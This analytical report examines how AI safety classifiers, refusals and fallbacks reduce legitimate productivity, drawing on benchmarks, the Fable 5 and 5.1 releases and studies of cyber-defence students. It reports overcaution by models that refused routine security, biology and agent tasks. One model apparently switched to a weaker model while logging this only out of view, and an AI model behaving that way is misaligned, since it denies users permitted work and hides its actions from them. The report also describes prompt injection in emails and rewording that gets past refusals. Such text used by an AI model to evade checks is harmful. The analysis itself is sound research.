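The Anthropic figures above don't show what customers of Fable 5.1 experience, because Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it adds in production. With the classifiers on, refusals are far more common in some subjects. Fable 5's system card lists a false refusal rate of 0.01 per cent through the API, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected much higher figures from outside evaluators who ran ordinary capability tests on the model. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them. It labelled science questions "cybersecurity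 or biology" and switched to a weaker model partway through, recording the switch only in a separate log.

Both results can be right because the system card tests the model's own judgement on a broad mix of sensitive topics, while the outside evaluators tested the whole product, partly on subjects its classifiers target. Employers are affected only by how the whole product behaves. The classifiers also change between releases. To compare them, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real security-related ones, then measured how many each system would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

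An outside tester can isolate the classifier's effect by sending the same questions to a model with lighter safeguards. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used general knowledge exam, and Claude Opus 4.8 as the control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so any measured rate may soon be out of date. The model may also be replaced soon. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after releasing Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

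LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* uses 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a biological hazard. It tested 16 set-ups, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. They refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, so every set-up let through more than a third of them.

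In many test sets, the harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as in danger, so it is hard to tell which difference the model reacted to. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) reduces this problem with 47 groups of three prompts that keep the framing of the task constant and vary only the biological risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use. In May 2026, 19 leading models given the same prompts refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of them. These rates include refusals of dual-use prompts, so a high rate may partly reflect deliberate policy. A low rate does not prove good judgement either, because three of the models also failed to refuse 15 extra prompts that any model should refuse.

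### Security students under attack

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used requests that people had made for their own purposes, whereas most of the prompts described so far were written by people or models as tests. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations, each consisting of one request and one answer. They treated every request as legitimate because the competition had authorised the work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

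| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
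| With both / with attack vocabulary only | 50.0% / 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude from these figures that attack vocabulary causes refusals, that telling the model one has permission makes refusal more likely, and that models refuse most often where defenders need help most. They add that attackers can pick models without safeguards, so the burden falls on defenders. The study deserves its prominence because the requests are realistic, but its details support some of these conclusions much better than others.

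#### What the study counted

The researchers found refusals by searching each answer for set phrases. They count "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail, as a refusal, but the phrases they list are apologies, statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. The search would miss a vague answer that contained none of these. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post on the study, calls the 12.2 per cent "outright" refusals and says that vague answers would raise the rate. In the paper, the 12.2 per cent already combines the outright refusals, softer deflections and vague answers that the search found.

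The search can also flag a helpful answer as a refusal, because a single match is enough and one of the listed phrases is "potentially malicious". A good answer about firewall settings or a suspicious file could easily contain those words, which might inflate the rates for hardening and malware analysis. But the phrase would be just as natural in log analysis, where the search found no refusals.

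Three of the researchers checked the method by labelling 200 answers by hand. The search had flagged 50 per cent of these answers, the researchers judged 35 per cent to be refusals, and their labels matched the search's on 80 per cent. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the search flagged only 12.2 per cent of the full dataset, so a simple random sample is unlikely to have contained 50 per cent flagged answers. The sample probably consisted of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. If so, the agreement figures imply that 65 of the flagged answers and 5 of the unflagged ones were refusals.

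Scaled up to the full dataset, that gives about 189 real refusals among the 291 flagged answers and about 105 more among the 2,099 unflagged ones, for a total of 294, or 12.3 per cent. By this estimate the headline rate is about right, but only because two large errors cancel out. About a third of the flagged answers are not refusals, and the search missed about a third of the real ones. The estimate of missed refusals is based on just five answers, so the true number could easily be half or double. There is also no reason to expect the errors to cancel within a single category such as system hardening.

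#### Attack vocabulary

The researchers marked a request as containing attack vocabulary if it used any of 11 terms, among them "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". They call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, because requests that contain it drew refusals 2.72 times as often. The published percentages show how rare these requests were. If x is the share with attack vocabulary, then:

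30.5x + 11.2(1 − x) = 12.2

The published rates imply that about 5 per cent of the requests contained attack vocabulary. The whole-number counts that best fit those rates are 118 such requests, 36 of them refused. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, followed requests that contained none of the terms. If the models had refused the 118 requests at the same rate as the others, the overall refusal rate would have fallen only from 12.2 to about 11.2 per cent. The 50 per cent refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation seems to be based on about ten requests.

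Campbell and colleagues also tested how well different features of a request predict a refusal, using a measure called AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

Attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation together scored only 0.572. This is compatible with a risk 2.72 times as high, because a rare word cannot explain many refusals. On the counts above, an attack term appears in 12.4 per cent of refused requests and 3.9 per cent of answered ones. A predictor that used only this fact would score:

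0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 = 0.54

In most pairs neither request contains such a term, so the predictor can only guess. The researchers also converted each whole request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A predictor based on the embeddings alone did far better, scoring 0.827. On average, 32.7 per cent of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent of the ten closest to an answered one.

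The paper therefore concludes that models respond to similarity in meaning rather than to keywords. Campbell's post still attributes the refusals to "surface-level lexical cues". The difference matters to a security team because staff could avoid refusals caused by keywords by choosing other words, but rewording will help less often if the subject itself is the trigger.

#### Statements of authorisation

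The 21.8 and 11.6 per cent refusal rates come from different requests, so the gap between them does not show that mentioning permission caused the extra refusals. A student is more likely to explain "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) when a request looks suspicious, and the model might have refused that request anyway. The search terms used to identify claims of permission also include "our network", "our system" and "competition", along with "blue team" and "authorized", so a passing mention of the team's own network counts as a claim of permission.

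To test whether the authorisation language contributed to the refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite the refused prompts without it. The refusal rate for the group of roughly 130 requests fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, a drop of about 11 refusals. But since they rewrote only refused prompts, the rate could not have risen. Models also sometimes answer on a second attempt when the prompt is unchanged, and the researchers report no repeat run of the original prompts for comparison. In the appendix, they promise a similar causal test for attack vocabulary, but the only rewriting instruction they print tells the model to keep that vocabulary.

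The paper shows only one rewrite in full, and it is less clear-cut than the claim it supports. A student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out, and Llama refused. Llama complied when the request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead of the try-out and "enhance our skills" instead of training "cyber athletes". The small change of wording clearly mattered, but the new version still presents the task as an exercise. Many vendors would also class an attack tool for training as dual-use, so at least some of the 291 refusals may have been intended.

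The researchers suggest that a claim of permission marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers so often make false ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the data support a more modest conclusion, that stating one's authorisation was not a reliable way to get help from these models.

#### The missing link to results

The competition scored how well each team did its job, which few studies of refusals do. According to the methods section, the researchers correlated each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but neither the results nor the appendix reports the outcome. That correlation would have been the closest thing in this literature to a measured effect on work. Even a strong one would have been hard to interpret, though, because a team under heavy attack would probably ask more questions about malware, meet more refusals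 and score worse, whether or not the refusals did any harm.

Some agents can now rephrase or retry after a refusal, as Claude Code's response to a block shows. This weakens Campbell and colleagues' argument that refusals will hurt autonomous agents more than people, which assumes that agents can do neither. Their concern that an agent might report a task as complete after failing a step is harder to dismiss, but the study did not test it.

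A fair estimate is that models refused or deflected about one in eight requests from student defenders in 2024, with large differences between models. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 98.4 per cent of security tasks, which suggests that newer models assess such requests better, though Anthropic wrote the tasks and ran them with its classifiers off.

### Judging the content of a request

If a model cannot check whether a user has permission, one option is to leave permission out of the decision. Linder and colleagues propose that developers decide cybersecurity requests by their technical content and ignore the stated purpose. They argue that existing practice is inconsistent. Three leading models refused a request to scrape user-generated content from websites that try to block scraping. The same models agreed to use a set of cloud credentials to find and download files with names suggesting passwords,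 and then to delete the audit logs. They refused the credentials request when the researchers added an openly malicious introduction to it, although the actions were the same.

The framework rates each request on five properties:

| Property | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
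| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Non-expert to expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

Four requests about the same program illustrate the first property. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security weaknesses contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. Writing an exploit as well adds a major component. A model that is also asked to find vulnerable targets on the internet and run the exploit against them would be carrying out nearly the whole attack.

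The other properties distinguish requests that a ban on topics would treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a script run when a user logs in to Windows with one to make software start automatically on a Cisco Meraki network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class. But Windows administrators often set up login scripts, the task takes little skill, and antivirus software is likely to notice abuse. The Cisco request is rarer, needs an expert and concerns a device with weaker detection, so a developer might reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

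A developer then combines the ratings into a policy, and the choice of policy determines how many legitimate users are refused. The strictest of the paper's three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It refuses a request to review a company's domain name settings and suggest stronger protection, because the experts rated the request as a medium risk even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack. The other two policies allow it. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest policy would block many useful defensive requests.

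Their framework could also improve the test sets. Most existing sets label each prompt only as safe or unsafe, often without a reason. With five ratings, a tester could report how often a model refuses requests that are common, beneficial and of little use to an attacker, separately from requests where refusal is defensible. Companies with different policies could then use the same test.

Linder and colleagues have not yet measured whether the proposal reduces false refusals. Human experts assigned all the ratings and sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially hard to judge. The framework also rates each request alone, so an attacker can split an attack into innocent-looking parts. Ignoring stated purpose would not help every student in the competition, because a tool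 that tries passwords across a network has the same content whoever asks for it. The framework might make the answers to such requests consistent, but they could all be refusals. For such work the researchers suggest giving verified users wider access, which would again require the paperwork of a trusted access programme.

### Filters for injected instructions

Some safeguards check what an AI tool reads rather than what the user asks. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document, email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will follow it. An email might contain invisible text that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. Filters scan incoming content for such instructions, but they can flag harmless text because of its wording, just as a model can refuse a harmless request because it contains the word "kill". A filter might flag a customer's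 email that says "please ignore my previous message" or a security team's own report that quotes an attack in full.

Testing for this requires harmless texts that resemble injected instructions. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 such texts containing words that often occur in real attacks, such as "ignore". The accuracy of leading filters fell to around 60 per cent on this set. Since none of the texts was an attack, the filters wrongly flagged about 40 per cent of them. Li and Liu attributed the errors to filters having learned to associate single words with attacks. Their own filter, which they trained to counter this, did considerably better.

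That 40 per cent comes from texts chosen to confuse 2024 filters, so it is weak evidence about ordinary inboxes or current products. Recent public testing focuses on the opposite error, missed attacks. Anthropic measures robustness to prompt injection by how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction. Its products also scan the content an agent retrieves before the agent acts on it. Claude Code's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent is for the separate check on actions and doesn't measure how often this scan flags harmless documents.

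An employer could measure this fairly easily by running a filter over a few thousand of its own old emails, support tickets and reports, and having someone read whatever it flags. The result would be more relevant to that employer than any public test, because documents vary by business. A software company's, for example, contain far more text that looks like instructions than a law firm's do. These false flags matter because workers may never see them. If a filter removes a paragraph from a supplier's contract before the agent summarises it, the summary can still look complete.

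### From test rates to lost work

Estimating a workplace's false refusal rate from a test set of look-alike prompts requires knowing what share of real requests resemble those prompts. Suppose that a model refuses 40 per cent of look-alikes, close to the worst result for OR-Bench in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, and never refuses other harmless requests. The hypothetical company whose staff make 2.2 million requests a year would have 880 false blocks if 1 request in 1,000 were a look-alike, and 88,000 if 1 in 10 were. At the earlier estimate of 8.8 minutes per block, the company would lose about 130 hours a year in the first case and 12,900 in the second.

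Test sets don't measure how often workplace requests contain attack vocabulary. Test designers choose prompts that are likely to provoke refusals, so a higher proportion of difficult prompts makes a test better but doesn't mean such prompts are more common at work. The competition data come closer, since the students wrote their requests to get a job done. Only about one in twenty of those requests contained attack vocabulary, even though the students were defending networks under attack. The share must be far lower in a marketing department, but it may be higher in a team that analyses malware all day.

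The tests also count every refusal equally, whether the question is about a Python process or about malware on a live server. The records from the competition end with the model's first answer, so they do not show whether a student rephrased the request, asked a teammate or gave up. To measure a refusal's effect on productivity, researchers have to follow the task to its end and compare it with the same work done without the safeguard.

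## Comparisons of the same work with safeguards on and off

A tester can measure how much a safeguard reduces productivity by giving the same model the same harmless tasks with and without it, then comparing the share of tasks completed, the time taken or the computing power used. If the model completes 80 of 100 tasks without the safeguard and 77 with it, the safeguard has lowered the completion rate by three percentage points.

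Comparing the same work with safeguards on and off measures the productivity loss more directly than counting refusals. An agent that finds another way to finish a task after being blocked loses some time but still completes it. A vague answer that spoils a report lowers the success rate, even though a search for refusal phrases would miss it. The comparison is fair only if nothing but the safeguard differs. Outsiders can rarely arrange this because they cannot switch off a vendor's classifiers. Anthropic can do so for its own models, and it has published results for the same models with stricter and looser safeguards.

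### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but with stricter safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's system card for the two models gives their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8 per cent. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points, or about one in twelve of Mythos 5.1's successes.

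The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1. It reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, and the difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone.

In its account of this benchmark, Anthropic does not state what happened to flagged tasks. In a note to another set of results, it explains that Opus 4.8 finished flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished flagged biology tasks, apart from a few cases that scored zero. The 5.1 points were therefore probably lost because flagged work went to a weaker model. Blocking those tasks outright would probably have lowered the score by more.

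The gap varies widely between benchmarks. The table adds figures from Anthropic's system card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (version 5) | Operating a desktop computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Toolathlon (version 5) | Office, shop and research tools | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (version 5) | Repairing software | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
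| SWE-bench Verified (version 5) | Repairing software | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5) | Science and engineering | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (version 5) | Command-line coding | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | Science and engineering | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary software repair and office tool tasks. The larger gaps were on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are closer to the subjects the classifiers monitor. Version 4.0, for example, includes computational biology.

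The table leaves out some of the work that the classifiers target. In the ProgramBench test, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 in June because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 per cent. Anthropic's September system card gives a score of 86.3 per cent for Fable 5 but no new score for Mythos 5, so it remains unclear how much the safeguards affect performance on such work.

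#### What the gap means for office work

Toolathlon Verified, a newer version of the test of office tools, is a better guide to how much AI-assisted work an office loses than the 5 per cent figure from Terminal-Bench. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on it 324 times with the public safeguards on. In 11 runs Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, and in another 4 the classifiers stopped the run, which counted as a failure.

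Anthropic gives no score for Mythos 5.1 on this test, so we can only estimate the loss from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 completed 77.8 per cent of its runs. At that rate, it would have completed about three of the four stopped runs, adding one percentage point to its score. The 11 fallbacks probably lowered the score little, since Opus 4.8 scored 79.9 per cent on the same test by itself. Overall, the safeguards reduced completions by roughly one task in a hundred for this kind of work.

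The Terminal-Bench gap matters more for a company that does computational biology or low-level programming, though the loss in its workplace could be larger or smaller than on the benchmark. It could be smaller because the agent worked alone, whereas an employee might notice the fallback and reword the request or switch back to the stronger model. It could be larger because the score records only whether a task succeeded, so the 5.1 points leave out any delay on tasks that succeeded after a long detour.

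### Pricing a fallback

An employer that cannot switch the safeguards off can still estimate what fallbacks cost it:

loss = share of tasks diverted × (score of the stronger model − score of the fallback model)

Terminal-Bench 2.1 allows a check on this formula, because Anthropic published every number in it. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 per cent of runs. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 per cent, so the predicted loss is:

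0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) = 1.1 points

The observed loss was 3.7 points, more than three times the predicted loss. Anthropic ran each model 445 times, so Fable 5 had about 16 fewer successes than Mythos 5, while the formula predicts 5 fewer. If fallbacks caused the whole difference, the success rate on the 93 diverted runs fell by about 18 points, although the average gap to the fallback model was only 5.3 points.

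One likely reason is that developers aim their classifiers at the subjects where a new model is most dangerous, which are often the subjects where it is furthest ahead of older models. The quality gap between the two models would then be larger on the diverted tasks than on the average task. The handover itself may also lower quality, because Opus 4.8 had to continue work that another model had begun. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, since with 445 runs per model, random variation alone could easily move the observed loss by 2 or 3 points.

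#### When the average gap is wrong

The average gap can also overstate the loss. Fable 5.1 routes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on ten kinds of life-science work. Five of them show the range of gaps between the two models.

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Points lost in a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | 9.1 |
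| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | 3.5 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a protein | 49.3% | 47.7% | 1.6 |
| Extending a published protocol | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data puzzles that human experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

The average loss across all ten tests is 1.4 points. A laboratory that mostly troubleshoots protocols would lose over six times as much, while one that analyses difficult datasets might do better after a fallback. An employer should therefore use the gap measured for its own kind of work, if one is available.

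The table also suggests that a better fallback model would reduce the loss without changing the classifier. Fable 5 sent biology requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 scores 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 in organic chemistry and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks. A chemist whose requests still trigger the classifier now gets a better answer.

#### Which share to use

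The other input, the share of work diverted, depends heavily on whether it is counted in runs or steps. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, the fallback model handled at least one step in 72 per cent of runs but less than 1 per cent of all steps. If the weaker model affects only the steps it handles, the share of steps is the right one to use. The share of runs gives a better estimate if one bad step can ruin the run, or if the weaker model continues to handle the work afterwards.

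Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that fallbacks occurred in less than 5 per cent of sessions in ordinary use. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5, with fallback on, four points above Opus 4.8 on its index of general ability. Multiplying that gap by 5 per cent gives an average loss of 0.2 points. If each diverted session instead lost 18 points, as the diverted runs on Terminal-Bench seem to have done, the average loss would still be below one point. Both estimates average over all users, most of whom never meet a fallback.

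#### Fallbacks and blocks

A fallback is much cheaper than a block. If every flagged run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had simply ended in failure, and those runs were otherwise as easy as the rest, the loss would have been:

0.209 × 88.0 = 18.4 points

That is five times the loss that Anthropic observed with fallback. Anthropic's apps automatically switch flagged requests to the weaker model, but its main programming interface blocks them unless the developer sets up a fallback. A company that builds Fable into its own software and overlooks this setting may lose far more work to the same classifier than its staff would lose in the app.

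### The computing cost of a classifier

A classifier uses computing power on every request it checks, including the harmless ones it lets through. *Constitutional Classifiers* measured this overhead in early 2025 for the first version of Anthropic's system for blocking weapons-related requests. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of running the model, even though the researchers had built them on a smaller model to save money. The system's 0.38 per cent refusal rate, mentioned earlier, came to about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's app.

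The relative size of the refusal and computing costs depends on the length of the task. Suppose that all 19 extra refusals were mistakes and that each cost $8.80, the figure from the earlier worked example. Spread over the whole sample, they would cost about 3 cents per conversation. For a short chat that costs 1 cent to run (an invented figure), the extra computing would add only a quarter of a cent, far less than the refusals. The extra computing would cost more in a long agent task. The software company Cursor measured an average cost of $3.53 for a coding task with Fable 5.1 at medium effort, and an overhead of 23.7 per cent would add 84 cents. An agent also goes through more checks in a long task, so its refusal cost would rise too.

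Developers have since found a design that needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system, the last of which Anthropic put into production. That version screens all traffic with a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals that the model already produces, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computation. If that check added 23.7 per cent to the computation for an exchange but only 5 per cent of exchanges reached it (an invented share), the average overhead would be 1.2 per cent, plus the small amount that the probe adds.

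Of the four versions, the production system was the hardest to get around and the cheapest to run, so better protection need not cost users more. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is harder to generalise, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it in the first week after deployment, before users had much time to change their habits, and because the system guards a narrow set of subjects. Anthropic uses the same two-stage design for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, but these cover a broader range of everyday technical work and deliberately include a wide safety margin.

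### Leaving attack skills out of training

A developer can also limit what a model learns. This avoids false alarms during use, but nobody can then use the skills the model never learned, including vetted customers for whom a vendor could have lifted a classifier.

Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of the cost. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks". Anthropic's system card for the model attributes its remaining security skill to general improvements in ability. The effect appears to differ sharply between the two halves of security work:

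| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Turning a known browser flaw into a working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 45% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2% | 80% |

A team that finds and repairs flaws would notice little difference between these models, but a penetration tester, who has to show that a flaw is exploitable, would lose a great deal. Performance in general programming and engineering does not seem to have declined, and Opus 5 did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

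This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between Fable and Mythos, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models. Anthropic released Opus 5 about six weeks later, and other changes in training may have hidden a loss or caused part of the gap in exploit development. A clean test would be to train one model with and without the security tasks and compare the two versions on the same work. The test would also need to treat skipping practice on security tasks, as Anthropic did, separately from removing documents about attacks from the training data. Removing the documents goes further and could take away knowledge that defenders use.

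### Testing safeguards on real work

Employers can run small comparisons for the safeguards they control. For example, a company could have an agent repeat a few hundred finished jobs with the company's filter for injected instructions on and then off, and count how many it completes each time. The test should use a copy of the company's systems, closed to outside content, so that switching the filter off exposes nothing. This would reveal damage that counting flags would not, such as incomplete summaries.

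Measuring how people respond to a block requires a workplace trial that randomly assigns them to strict or lighter safeguards, because repeating old jobs cannot show this. Researchers would record how much work each group finished and how long it took, and graders who did not know which group had produced the work would assess its quality. Researchers would also need to include work done outside the approved tool, since a strict safeguard might otherwise appear to save time by driving people elsewhere.

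The main difficulty is that the average loss is small. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (normal variation between people ÷ effect to detect)²

In the worked example of a company with 500 staff, the average worker loses a little under two minutes a day to false blocks, or about 0.4 per cent of an eight-hour day. If people's output normally varies by 20 per cent (an invented figure), a trial would need more than 40,000 people in each group to detect a loss that small. The company's chemists lose 46 minutes a day, or nearly 10 per cent, so about 70 in each group would be enough. A trial should therefore recruit the specialists whom safeguards affect most. A trial of general office staff would probably find no effect, even if some of them were losing hours each week.

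A more efficient design would randomise individual requests, sending each one the classifier flagged to either the stronger model or the weaker one. The trial would then include only requests that the safeguard affected. If fallback lowered success by 18 points, as it may have done on Terminal-Bench, fewer than 100 flagged requests in each group would be enough to detect the drop.

This design needs the vendor's cooperation. It also needs careful limits, because some flagged requests are dangerous. The vendor could restrict the trial to vetted staff and to requests that it blocks only as a precaution, such as scans of public systems. The staff would also have to consent and be shown which model had answered. Hiding this from them would make the comparison cleaner, but it would repeat the problem with Fable 5's original invisible safeguard.

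## Usage data from deployed safeguards

The vendor of an AI tool can see every time its safeguards are triggered in real use. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic changed the safeguards four times in the next five months and usually published a figure for the effect.

| Date (2026) | Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
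| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Less than 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard fired |
| 30 June | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | None for harmless requests | |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks, in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity false positives in one passage, all cybersecurity interventions in another |
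| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | All blocks, in early testing |

Only the launch figure is a rate. The later figures are reductions from levels the announcements leave out, so customers cannot calculate from them how often Fable 5.2 falls back today.

### The launch figure

Anthropic published the 5 per cent figure on launch day and called it early data, so it must describe use before the general release. Three days later the model went offline because of export controls, and it returned on 1 July with a different cybersecurity classifier. The only overall rate therefore covers almost none of the time the public used Fable 5. The announcement also does not define a session, which could be a single question or an agent's overnight run.

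A rate of 5 per cent could mean that every user meets a fallback in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty meets one every time. For biology, the second is closer to the truth, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". The outside test with exam questions, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of what this meant in June. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, very unevenly:

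| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked introductory biology more often than virology, although virology warrants more caution. With only 15 questions in each subject, the difference could be partly due to chance. The classifier let all 15 computer security questions through, but this is limited reassurance because a classifier that blocked as many as one in five such questions could still let 15 through in a row. Exam questions about security are also unlike the code that people bring to a coding agent.

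These results are compatible with Anthropic's 5 per cent. The classifier blocked 32 of 45 questions (71 per cent) across biology, chemistry and medicine, excluding virology. Two invented examples show how the block rate could vary between a company and a teaching hospital using the same model and classifier. If 2 per cent of the company's sessions contained one such question, 1.4 per cent of all its sessions would include a block. If 80 per cent of the hospital's sessions did, 57 per cent would include a block.

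The blocks in this test were also harsher than fallbacks. Claude Code returned an error that mentioned a likely violation of the usage policy. According to the test's write-up, a single error of this kind can stop the whole job when one agent directs several others.

Anthropic reported that the 30 June classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged the extra flags on routine coding and debugging but did not say how many there were. A software team would have needed its own records from before and after the change to measure any lost productivity.

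### The August biology update

During the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier so that they described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Students and people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means, benefited most.

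The effect on all fallbacks, whatever their subject, was smaller and depended on the product. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic put it at 67 per cent on Claude.ai, its chat service, 55 per cent on Cowork, its agent for office work, 17 per cent on Claude Code and 7 per cent on the API. These four numbers make it possible to estimate how much of each product's fallback problem was about biology:

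biology's share of fallbacks = fall in all fallbacks ÷ fall in biology fallbacks

For Claude.ai this gives 0.67 / 0.85, or 79 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other products, assuming that biology fallbacks fell by 85 per cent on every product and that other fallbacks stayed the same.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
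| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| API | 7% | 8% | 1% |

A workplace using the chat service could expect two-thirds fewer fallbacks, but a company that had built Fable 5 into its own software through the API would see only 7 per cent fewer, despite the headline figure of 85 per cent.

The estimate for Claude.ai is fairly reliable. Biology fallbacks cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so they must have made up at least 67 per cent of the total there. The estimate for the API is much less reliable, because the small overall fall in fallbacks there has two possible explanations. Biology may have been a small share of the API's fallbacks, as assumed in the table, or it may have been a large share made up mostly of professional research, which the new classifier still deliberately blocks.

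Anthropic's later wording somewhat supports the second explanation. The August announcement applied the 85 per cent reduction to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If the narrower description is accurate, a drug company should have expected little reduction in fallbacks. Customers could easily have missed this qualification. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported only that medical or biology questions would have 85 per cent fewer interventions.

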